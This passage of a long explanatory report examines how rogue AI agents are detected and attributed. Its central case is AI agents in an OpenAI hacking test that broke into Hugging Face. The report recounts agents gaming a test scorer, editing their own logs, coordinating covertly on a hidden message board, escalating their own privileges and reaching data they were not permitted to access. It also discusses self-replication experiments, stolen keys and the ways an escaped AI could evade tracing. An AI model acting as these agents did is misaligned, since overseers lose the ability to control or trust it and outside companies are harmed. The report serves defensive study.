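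These matches resemble the way Velk's phone, passport and bank card confirmed one another at the airport, except that none of them describes the agents themselves. Neither company's account describes anyone recognising the agents by their writing or by patterns that revealed the model. The two investigations were linked by a storage account the agents used for five days, keys they kept, and a server they depended on but didn't own. The single-use addresses didn't contribute to the match. This fits the earlier suggestion that an investigator should concentrate on whatever an adversary keeps longest, although one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

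Security company Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* argues that the case was closed only because OpenAI came forward. There were few of the usual clues to a hacker's identity, with no online persona and no known group repeating its old methods. That account is mostly right, but Hugging Face had the server name and the storage account in its files, and the police could have asked Organization 1 who had been connecting to that account. This might well have led them to OpenAI. The inquiry might also have stalled there, because agents had taken control of the server as well, and a detective could reasonably have taken OpenAI for another victim.

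### What only the operator could see

Descriptions of the attacker varied with who was investigating and what they could see. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", in the singular. Once OpenAI opened its records, it could tell that two models were involved: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release, which did most of the work. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted about 1,200 agents on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

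The operator's records also showed that Hugging Face was wrong to conclude that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research read the models' written reasoning in the transcripts and found that the agents already had a way of producing answers. They were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Hugging Face had good evidence for its conclusion, since the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests, but a record of actions without the reasoning behind them can fit more than one purpose.

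The same transcripts show that the agents put a great deal of effort into altering the logs of their own actions. They were trying only to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI still worked out what had happened. But an operator's log is weaker evidence if the agent could edit it. The decisive matches were fairly safe from such tampering because Hugging Face held one half of each.

OpenAI had been able to trace its agents inside its own network weeks earlier. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of the network for open connections, and staff linked it to an ExploitGym test. The on-call employee advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after a server failed, responders found an unauthorised administrator account on it. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these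 as warnings the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI could easily identify the agents on 27 June because it had started the test itself and could look up what was running. Its staff did not consider that the agents might do the same thing to someone else. Even after Hugging Face publicly described an attack by AI agents, OpenAI did not search its own systems until an unrelated alert prompted it to do so three days later.

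### The Medicare portal and other cases

An earlier break-in became known only because of this one. On 18 June, OpenAI had an agent researching medical spending in Australia. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and obtained public and non-public files there, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

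After the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI began to search its records for other unintended behaviour, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. It searched "billions" of test and training runs and found the Medicare case on 11 August, 54 days after the event. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

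The government had its own delays. Documents released to the Australian parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency took until 15 September to confirm that its website had the weakness OpenAI described, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

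Hugging Face detected an intruder but couldn't identify it, while the Australian government was told the intruder's identity before it had started looking for one. The number of actions probably explains much of this difference, since several hundred agents working for days are easier to notice than one agent fetching files from a statistics website in the early morning. OpenAI had the evidence in its records the whole time but had no reason to search them until another case prompted it to, so the missing condition, in Ballard's terms, was a way to retrieve the record.

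OpenAI's report also describes a smaller episode. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated research used leaked keys to set up a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet in ways the rules didn't allow. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the episode to the July break-in. It published its account of the episode 92 days later.

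| Case | First sign | Who identified the agents | By which trace | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay on Hugging Face, 26 May | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet use | OpenAI | Its own records | 92 days to the report of 26 August |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI's search of old runs | OpenAI | Its own records of the run | 54 days to the finding, 84 to telling the government |
| Scanning of OpenAI's own network, June | Security alert on 27 June | OpenAI | The test that was running | Alert one day after the agents took over a server |
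| Hugging Face break-in, 11–13 July | Security alerts at Hugging Face | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Two stolen credentials, a storage account and a server name | 9 days from entry to the match |

The operator identified the agent in every case in the table, and in three of them it needed only its own records. Only the Hugging Face case required evidence from an outsider. That case was also resolved much faster than the Medicare case, partly because the victim was already investigating the break-in when OpenAI called.

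All four rows concern one company, so they are limited evidence about the industry. Another case involves Google, whose Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, according to a brief mention in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item about the Medicare case. The item gives no details of who noticed the intrusions or from what trace, so the case does not help explain how anyone identifies an agent.

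### How long companies take to disclose

A larger count comes from Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems and so benefits if customers worry about rogue agents. The company keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which an agent did something harmful that its operator hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days.

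In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made its statement 12 days after the first action that Hugging Face recovered, while the Medicare case took more than three months to become public. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years".

The median doesn't measure how long it takes to identify an agent. A company may identify one within a day and then spend weeks repairing the fault or consulting lawyers before disclosing the incident, as the 30 days between OpenAI's Medicare finding and its email suggest. The median also probably underestimates how long disclosure takes, because the ledger as of 30 October could include a September incident only if it had been disclosed within two months. Slower disclosures were still to come, and incidents that are never disclosed can't be counted.

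Of the 59 disclosures in the ledger, only 12% (about seven) gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the cause. Outsiders would therefore have very little information for learning to recognise a particular model from its past incidents. If Hugging Face had searched such a collection in July for attacks like the one against it, it would seldom have found out which model was responsible.

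Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. It would apply only to companies that join, which would disclose certain incidents with AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. If one member's agents attacked another member, shared records could help the two companies learn sooner that they were investigating the same event, instead of discovering it by accident.

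### Agents that somebody was running

These cases are a biased sample. An incident reaches the public list of AI break-ins largely because somebody could recognise the AI. OpenAI's agents ran on the infrastructure of a company that stored transcripts, had monitoring tools, could look up which test was running and was willing to admit responsibility. If an agent without such an operator broke into a company, the company might record an ordinary hack by an unknown person, and the case would be missing from this sample.

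The agents were also hiding mostly from a scoring program and weren't trying to evade the police. They kept using one storage account for days and left their logs on a machine that the victim could reach. A more careful adversary might avoid both habits, but that would take effort and make it harder for many agents to work together.

Suppose an AI hosting itself on computers it had rented or taken over broke into Hugging Face in the same way. Hugging Face's records would still contain the stolen credentials and the storage account. If the same account turned up at a second victim, investigators could link both break-ins to one actor about as well as they did in July. A server name would still lead to whichever computer the AI was using.

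Attribution would be much harder if an AI were hosting itself, though this is an inference, since none of the cases here involved such an AI. Nobody would call to ask for the credentials to be cancelled. Investigators would have no list of running tests to consult, and unless they seized a machine that held transcripts, they would have none to show how many agents had taken part or what they were after. The closest observed situation is probably Hugging Face's on 16 July, when it had a detailed account of what the intruder had done and several identifiers that led to bystanders, but no name for the intruder.

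## What must an AI still have in order to run?

An AI that hosted itself could do without a name, a phone or a fixed address, but it would still need chips, electricity and an internet connection, and somebody would have to pay for these or lose them to theft. Any of these needs could provide an identity anchor.

Bollinger and colleagues, who wrote the profile of an escaped agent mentioned earlier, have examined these needs in the most detail. Working for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, they spent twelve weeks reviewing the literature and interviewing 14 unnamed specialists in fields such as AI security, open-source investigation and nuclear non-proliferation. Only four of the interviews covered infrastructure, so the study's findings on infrastructure are largely the informed opinions of four people.

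Besides the escaped agent, the study covers the threat from an agent that an organisation installs on purpose, for example to manage a defence ministry's supplies, and that gradually goes beyond what its owners intended. Tracing hardware and money is mainly useful for finding an escaped agent. An installed agent runs on its owner's machines at its owner's expense, and everybody knows which system it is, so the difficulty is noticing that it is doing something wrong.

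Bollinger and colleagues also sort the traces an agent leaves by how somebody has set it up, because this determines who can see them.

| Type of deployment | Who sees most of the activity | What an outsider may see |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation runs the agent in the cloud for its own use | The organisation and its model provider | Mistakes, such as a log file left open to the internet |
| A vendor builds the agent into software that it sells | The vendor, while each client sees only a filtered part | The vendor's security record and any published list of components |
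| The agent's tools run on the operator's machine and the model runs at a provider | The operator and the provider | Connections to the provider's known addresses |
| Everything runs on the operator's own hardware | The operator | Almost nothing, apart from leaks or flaws in public code |

In the first two cases, outsiders see evidence of the agent only if someone makes a mistake or a company chooses to publish documents. Only the split arrangement in the third row leaves a trace that outsiders could see every time the agent works. An escaped agent could use either that arrangement or the fully local one.

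### Chips and where they are

A chip is in one place and usually has a known buyer. If the police seize the machine, it may still contain the agent's weights, notes and passwords. Whoever owns the machine or runs the building is in the best position to see what it is doing.

An AI is only weakly tied to any one machine. One open-weight model that researchers have used in copying experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about 16 minutes (119 × 8 = 952 seconds). Once the AI is running on another machine, the old one matters only for what is still on it.

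The number of suitable machines depends on the model. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that running a leading model takes at least 8 to 16 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and that some designs need 72 or more. Other interviewees doubted that a model on consumer hardware could do much. One, a software engineer, said models on machines costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart". If these interviewees are right, a capable AI needs equipment that is mostly in commercial data centres, which keep customer records.

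AI adversaries may soon be able to run without a data centre. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match the best models from a year or less earlier. Such a model would still be behind the best of its own day, but a crime that needs only last year's ability would no longer need a data centre.

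In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key built into it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but couldn't make it seem nearer without copying the key or moving the chip.

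Such a check would help to find smuggled chips, which was the purpose of the bill. It would be much less useful for finding an AI, because it shows where a chip is but not what is running on it or for whom. If an escaped agent rented a GPU in Finland, the chip would be exactly where its owner had reported it. The check might still expose a secret data centre full of smuggled chips, but an AI that rents or hijacks ordinary machines does not need one. Satellite pictures have a similar limit. One interviewee pointed out that they can show large data centres under construction, but they would not reveal a thousand GPUs rented in existing buildings.

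### Rented and hijacked machines

A company that rents out servers has records that a satellite can't capture: the customer's account and payment details, the IP address the customer logs in from, and how hard each machine is working. It can also switch the machine off. If the customer moves to another company, those records remain, and an investigator can look for the same payment card or IP address at the new one.

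If the AI has hijacked the server, the account and payment details belong to the victim. Bollinger and colleagues note that an escaped agent is still connected to the laboratory that built it and the people who deployed it, but that this connection becomes harder to establish as the agent acquires its own machines. How much this matters depends on whether AI models can obtain computers and move onto them.

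METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. Discussion then was mostly about what future models might do. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-replication into parts such as obtaining resources, copying weights out of a system, and starting and maintaining copies on new machines. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of these parts, but they concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. Later that year the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

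*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Each agent had to break into a server with a known type of weakness, copy an AI model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy to answer questions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU, succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts it didn't refuse (33%), or 27% if its 11 refusals are counted as failures.

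Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81%) to copy a Qwen model, while Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36. The researchers supplied the Qwen weights because the Claude models' own weights are on machines their developer controls. To copy itself, an escaped agent built on a closed model would first have to steal its own weights. Otherwise it could leave behind only a weaker model with a copy of its instructions.

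In one experiment, the researchers gave a single prompt to an agent on a server in Canada. The agent broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In separate trials with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. An agent that could keep trying might still succeed despite such low rates.

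However, the researchers had prepared all four servers for the experiment. They gave each one a single easy weakness and no defences, left a usable password where the agent could find it, and told the agent where to look. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs. Few servers on the internet have such GPUs, and the experiments didn't test whether a model could find suitable servers. The results are good evidence that a model can move to a poorly defended machine once it has found one, but they are weak evidence that a model could spread across the internet today.

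Copying also leaves traces. A server's owner might notice a very large file arriving, or GPUs running at high load with no job assigned to them. But both are routine at a company that works with AI, and the owner might not react in time. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 industry report in which the median time to detect an intrusion was ten days. At an hour per copy, that is enough time for 240 copies one after another, if there are enough machines to take.

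According to Air and colleagues, models' success rate on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. They also report that the leading developers gave the ability less formal weight over that period. OpenAI moved self-replication to a category that no longer delays a release, and Anthropic removed it from the thresholds that trigger one level of its safeguards.

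### Traffic to inference providers

An agent can use somebody else's large machines instead of having its own. The software that opens files and runs commands can be on a cheap computer, while the model runs at an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own hardware and sells access to them. Each step of the agent's reasoning then requires a request to the provider. The content is encrypted, but whoever operates the network can see which machine is contacting a provider and how often.

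Bollinger and colleagues argue that the best models need so much hardware that only a few companies in the world can run them. An agent that relies on such a model has to send its reasoning through one of those companies, however many accounts and servers it uses. Bollinger and colleagues call monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", wording that comes from the cybersecurity director.

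The argument about concentration seems right, but it doesn't follow that someone watching the traffic could pick out a rogue agent. Programmers and companies now send providers so many requests that volume alone is not a reliable sign of one, as the study acknowledges. Another of the four interviewees had worked for years on tools meant to flag abnormal server and browser activity automatically, and said, "we never really succeeded at that". A third thought it futile to try to distinguish agents from people by their technical traces.

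Anyone can look up a provider's internet addresses, but only network operators, the provider and agencies with powers of interception can see in bulk who connects to them. The study, which argues overall for detection with public information, says that outsiders can monitor this traffic without special access, but its description elsewhere of the method as close to signals intelligence is more accurate.

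The provider sees much more than someone watching the network does. It can read both the requests and the answers, unless it has agreed not to keep logs, as some providers do for business customers. But it sees only accounts, not the actors behind them, so a software company that builds a model into its product and serves hundreds of clients may look like one large customer.

The theft of METR's key was an accidental test of this. METR (2026) explains that in March 2026 a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account with a model developer. A fault in the researcher's software switched off the log-in check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got the key by asking one of the agents for it.

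METR missed $600,000 worth of use by a stranger over the three weeks that followed, even though it knew which evaluations it was running and so was unusually well placed to notice. But its evaluations themselves use a lot of computing, and staff were used to strange error messages from the provider's systems. The internal dashboard didn't show all users when the provider was refusing excess requests. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key. An outsider who sees only encrypted traffic is unlikely to do better than the account holder did.

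OpenAI had even better access in July because it held its own agents' transcripts, but it too was slow to notice the break-in at Hugging Face. The transcripts became useful only once people knew what to look for. Inference providers may therefore be more useful for following up a lead than for detecting an attack.

They are also a good place to stop an agent, because cancelling one key cuts off every copy that uses it. The copies could continue with another key, but each replacement has to come from somewhere, and a provider that recognises the same work under the new key can cancel that too. (Whether it can recognise the work depends on the behaviour of the agents, which is a separate question.)

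### Models that need no provider

An agent whose model runs on the operator's own hardware doesn't contact an inference provider. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that this leaves almost no traces visible from outside. There is no inference bill, and no third party has a log of the model's use. When the agent uses the web, its connections look much like those of a person using the same machine.

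The agent would need an open-weight model or stolen weights. The best closed models are available only through their developers or licensed providers, so the value of watching providers depends partly on how much weaker open-weight models are. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, on an index combining results from many tests, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

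The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. UK AISI tested two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The two organisations used different tests, so their rough agreement makes the estimate more credible.

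If the lag stays at four to seven months, models as good at hacking as the best ones on sale in July 2026 will become available for anyone to download between November 2026 and February 2027. Watching providers would still cover agents that need the very best models. That coverage might matter a great deal if defenders had already used the newest models to fix the weaknesses an older model could exploit, but it would do little to protect targets that were slow to make repairs.

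The strongest open-weight models are too large for a laptop, so an AI that ran one itself would need a server with several GPUs, which it would have to rent, buy or hijack. If it rented the server, it would avoid the inference provider's logs, but the hosting company would have its account and payment details. The cases with almost no outside trace are those where the AI runs on hardware somebody already owns, either with the owner's consent or without their knowledge.

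### What a thousand agents would cost

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million output tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and providers charge for each one. The estimate implies a price of $15 per million tokens and an agent that writes about 58 tokens every second, day and night. For 1,000 such agents the annual cost is

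1,000 agents × $75 a day × 365 days = $27,375,000

This leaves out the text the agents read, which providers also charge for, so the real bill at that price would be higher. Prices also vary between models. For 1,000 agents, each extra dollar per million output tokens adds $1.825 million to the annual bill, so a model at $2 would cost $3.65 million a year and one at $30 would cost $54.75 million.

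Agents could also run an open-weight model on rented GPUs. According to Air and colleagues, in May 2026 the smaller Qwen models needed one A100 GPU, which cost $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and a larger one needed two H100 GPUs, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair.

| How 1,000 agents run for a year | Cost |
|---|---|
| At a provider charging $15 per million output tokens | $27.4 million |
| On one pair of H100 GPUs per agent | $43.8 million to $70.1 million |
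| On one A100 GPU per agent | $8.8 million to $17.5 million |
| On one A100 GPU for every ten agents | $0.9 million to $1.8 million |

The last row is probably the most realistic for small models, because one GPU can usually answer several requests at once. The number ten is an assumption, and the true number depends on the model and how fast each agent has to work. An AI could therefore run a large group of modestly capable agents for a year for about the price of a house in an expensive city. A group using a leading model would cost as much as a medium-sized company.

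Either sum has to reach a provider or hosting company. A single customer who spent $75,000 a day would probably hear from the company's sales staff, and possibly from an investigator. If the agents divided the spending among 1,000 accounts, each would spend about $2,300 a month, which is an ordinary bill for a small software firm. But the AI would then need a means of payment for every account and a way to get money into them. Banks, card companies and currency exchanges can see parts of that flow, and if one source funds many of the accounts, it links them.

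Cryptocurrency would remove the bank from part of the payment chain. Transfers on many networks are public, so an investigator could still follow coins between wallets, though a wallet needn't have a name attached. One interviewee warned Bollinger and colleagues that analysts might infer too much about a particular agent from these records. The study lists agents' financial traces among the subjects that most need research and gives no example of an investigator finding an agent by following its money.

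### Access that somebody else pays for

All of this assumes that the AI pays its bills. The $600,000 of credit taken from METR would have paid for one agent for 8,000 days at $75 a day, or about 380 agents for the three weeks. The thief paid nothing, so there was no payment to trace. There is no evidence that the thief was an AI, but an agent could have used the key in the same way.

Stolen keys are common. Biometric Update reports that Google found a criminal server holding more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud platforms and AI services. In May 2026, a second group of attackers targeted METR. They used AI agents heavily and may have been seeking access to leading models. METR found no sign that they obtained any private data.

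A stolen key removes the money trail but leaves the provider's log, which records what the thief asked for and which internet addresses the requests came from. The real owner may also notice the theft at any time and cancel the key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. A hijacked server leaves fewer traces, since it involves neither a payment nor a provider's log, but servers with good GPUs are much rarer than keys. An AI that wanted to leave as few traces as possible would have to accept a weaker model, unreliable access or less computing power.

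### Customer checks and human helpers

Providers could try to verify who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The practice was still uneven in June 2026, when Bollinger and colleagues wrote that people could buy access to models under a pseudonym. Anthropic had by then announced an identity check for some new customers.

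Such checks are an obstacle for software. RepliBench includes a simple version of one, and UK AISI describes the ability it tests as crucial for accessing the ordinary financial system. But RepliBench uses simulated services where possible, so passing its tests wouldn't show that an agent could deceive a real bank.

Once an account is open, the provider mostly recognises the customer by a key. According to Biometric Update, the US standards agency NIST has warned that a fixed key doesn't prove who is presenting it. The agency recommends that agents use credentials that expire quickly and work only for the intended recipient. If METR's key had expired after a day, the thief would have had to steal a new one about twenty times. Short-lived keys would force an AI to keep returning to whatever issues them, and each return is another chance to catch it, although the keys would not identify it.

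The simplest way for an AI to pass an identity check would be to find a person to do it. It might hire a contractor to rent servers, pay somebody to lend a bank account, or persuade a sympathiser to keep a machine running at home. The helper might not know that the employer was an AI. But investigators can trace the helper in the usual way. If a contractor rents the servers, they can use his email address as a selector, and the messages containing his instructions may lead back to the AI. Even if he knows very little about what he is working for, he can tell the police where the machines are and how he gets paid.

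## Do memory and communication between copies give them away?

An AI that uses a contractor to rent servers has to send him instructions and keep a record of what it has told him, what it has paid and which machines he has rented. Anton Velk would keep most of this in his head, but a copied AI has to store it outside any one instance's context, which is lost when the instance stops.

Persistent state is information that an agent keeps from one session to the next. A coordination channel is any medium through which instances pass information to one another. The two often overlap because a file that one instance writes as a reminder becomes a message when another instance reads it.

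### What copies have to share

Bollinger and colleagues describe how software gives an agent a memory. During a session, the software keeps recent exchanges in fast, temporary storage under a session number. When the session closes, it moves them to long-term databases that later sessions can search. Investigators are mainly interested in these databases because they still exist after the instance has stopped.

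| What copies share | Where they can keep it | What a defender may learn by finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and results | Files, databases, online storage | What the copies know, what they have done and how they work |
| Task lists | A shared document or message board | How many workers there are, who does what and what comes next |
| Credentials | A password store, or the notes themselves | Which systems the copies can enter, including some they haven't used yet |
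| Encryption keys | Each machine, or a shared store | The content of intercepted messages, and which messages one key-holder signed |
| Funds | A bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | Past payments, the source of the money and the remaining balance |

Unlike notes, money can't be copied for each instance. If two instances both try to spend the last $75 in a wallet, one of the payments fails. The copies therefore have to share a wallet or divide the money among several wallets, which then have to be refilled.

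Shared storage can link accounts that have nothing else in common. Suppose 300 accounts use different names, addresses and payment cards. An analyst comparing them two at a time would have 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs to check. But if all 300 open the same private folder, the storage company's access log lists them together, even if the analyst can't read anything in the folder.

Visits to a shared memory store can link copies to each other only if strangers have no reason to use the store. Millions of people visit the same public websites, so a visit to one of them doesn't connect a copy to the others. If the store is on the operator's own computer, outsiders see almost nothing of it, as Bollinger and colleagues say of fully local agents in general. But copies running elsewhere have to connect to that computer, and network operators can see the connections.

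A store can also outlast the agents that filled it. On 19 July 2026, while OpenAI was still unaware that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and software left by earlier agents. These were in a part of OpenAI's network that anyone there could read. According to OpenAI, the agents used them to make themselves administrators again. Following the keys would have connected the two sets of agents, which an analyst who grouped agents by their weights would have treated as unrelated. But the second set may have just come across the keys. A shared secret proves that two agents had access to the same material, but not that they were working together.

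### The message board of July 2026

The most detailed record of copies sharing work comes from ExploitGym, the hacking test whose agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, reconstructed how those agents communicated.

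From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and its own isolated computer. All of them could install software from one internal package store. Agents could see each other's requests to the store, so an agent could notice that others were using it. One agent discovered that it could create folders there and write messages in their names. By about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it had concluded that its task was impossible, and it used a folder name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

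By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and the founder called itself PHASEONE10841. They began nearly every message with "zz". Folder names are short, so the agents cut files into fragments and posted each one as a separate entry. About 5,200 files took up some 973,000 entries.

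About ten hours after the board began, a newly started agent asked for the founder's notes. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget left. The founder posted a compressed file of its findings, and the newcomer noted in its reasoning that it could skip one check because its "predecessor" had already done it. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originally came from the newcomer.

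The agents divided the work among themselves. Some looked for weaknesses in software, some searched for passwords, and some mainly coordinated the others. A few acted as recruiters, persuading agents that were low on budget to try experiments that could ruin those agents' chances of passing the test. Some agents left behind small programs that posted to the board after the agents had stopped.

The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. An agent could "own" a job, put a hold on it or veto another agent's plan. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown before taking over. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead.

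Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began to sign their messages. An agent would publish one half of a pair of cryptographic keys, keep the other half secret and use it to produce signatures that the others could check. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. The agents had run into Douceur's problem of telling identities apart, and their solution was to give themselves lasting identifiers. An outsider who obtained the messages could use the same signatures to link everything signed with one key, wherever it appeared. (A key can be copied too, so a signature identifies whoever holds the key, which may be several instances.)

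Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and another agent confirmed that it worked. The share of the board's users taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in all. Of the 533 active on the board in that period, over 90% joined, most of them soon after they arrived.

Most agents apparently joined without being ordered to. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, but had no time to check the labels in detail. Only 25 agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 mentioned getting information about the test's automatic scorer. A few agents refused to take part, but no agent is known to have tried to alert a human.

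The 90% figure covers only agents that were already reading the board, a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They were also mostly stuck. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, with some limits. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine researchers, and received the board's 1.2 million entries and about 1,300 transcripts. They traced 100 random messages and found a likely author in the transcripts for 99. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

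They couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to analyze it. They found errors in that analysis and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. The counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than the explanations of the agents' behavior.

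### What a monitor could have seen, and when

A person or program watching the board would have had more than two days' warning. The times below are approximate because the investigators had to reconstruct many of them.

| Time (UTC) | What appeared on the board | Hours before agents first read data from Hugging Face's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | The first request for help | 54 |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 1,188 messages from 53 agents | 51 |
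| 9 July, soon after 08:00 | A request for Hugging Face credentials | 45 |
| 10 July, soon after 09:40 | Working Hugging Face credentials | 19 |

The first two rows show only that agents were communicating when they were supposed to be isolated. That was reason enough to stop the test, but it didn't indicate whom the agents would attack. The request for credentials named Hugging Face, which the agents later attacked. A monitor that understood the request would have had almost two days to cancel the credentials or warn the company.

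The messages would have been hard to understand because they were strings of abbreviations joined by underscores and referred to tasks and earlier messages that the reader had to know already. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A monitor could more easily have noticed the pattern than understood the messages, since a package store has no ordinary reason to acquire a thousand folders starting with "zz" in three hours. But these entries made up only about 6% of some 20 million in that part of the store, so somebody would have had to think of looking.

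OpenAI's staff had come across such boards before. The agent that a team caught breaking the internet rules in late May was using one, and so were the agents behind the 27 June security alert, Axios reports. When OpenAI replaced the failed package store in early July, it happened to erase the board, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current monitoring system, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had not been running the system on these tests. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but nobody outside the company has checked it. OpenAI had also improved its monitors after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how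 they would handle an unfamiliar one.

No outsider could have used the board as a warning, because it was inside OpenAI's network. If an AI ran on machines it had rented or taken over, the equivalent might be a folder at a storage company or a database on a hijacked server. The company or the server's owner could examine it, but would need a reason to look. The police would first have to find out which company or owner to ask.

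### Why botnets stopped relying on one server

Police and security companies have long attacked coordination channels, because botnets depend on them. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. In the simplest design, every infected computer gets its orders from one command server, so an investigator can run the malicious software on a test machine, see which address it contacts and try to take over that address.

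If the takeover succeeds, the operator can no longer give orders. Defenders can also redirect the traffic to their own server, known as a sinkhole. Infected computers worldwide then connect to the sinkhole, which gives the defenders a list of machines that had nothing in common except the server that controlled them. An AI's memory store could link its accounts in the same way.

In November 2008, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a hosting company in California that housed the command servers of several botnets. Estimates of the resulting drop in junk email worldwide ranged from about half to three quarters. But one of the botnets, Srizbi, had fallback software that used the date to calculate new web addresses where it would check for commands. The security company FireEye worked out the rule and registered the addresses before the criminals could. FireEye stopped after about two weeks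 because of the cost, and the criminals registered the next addresses and regained control of the infected computers.

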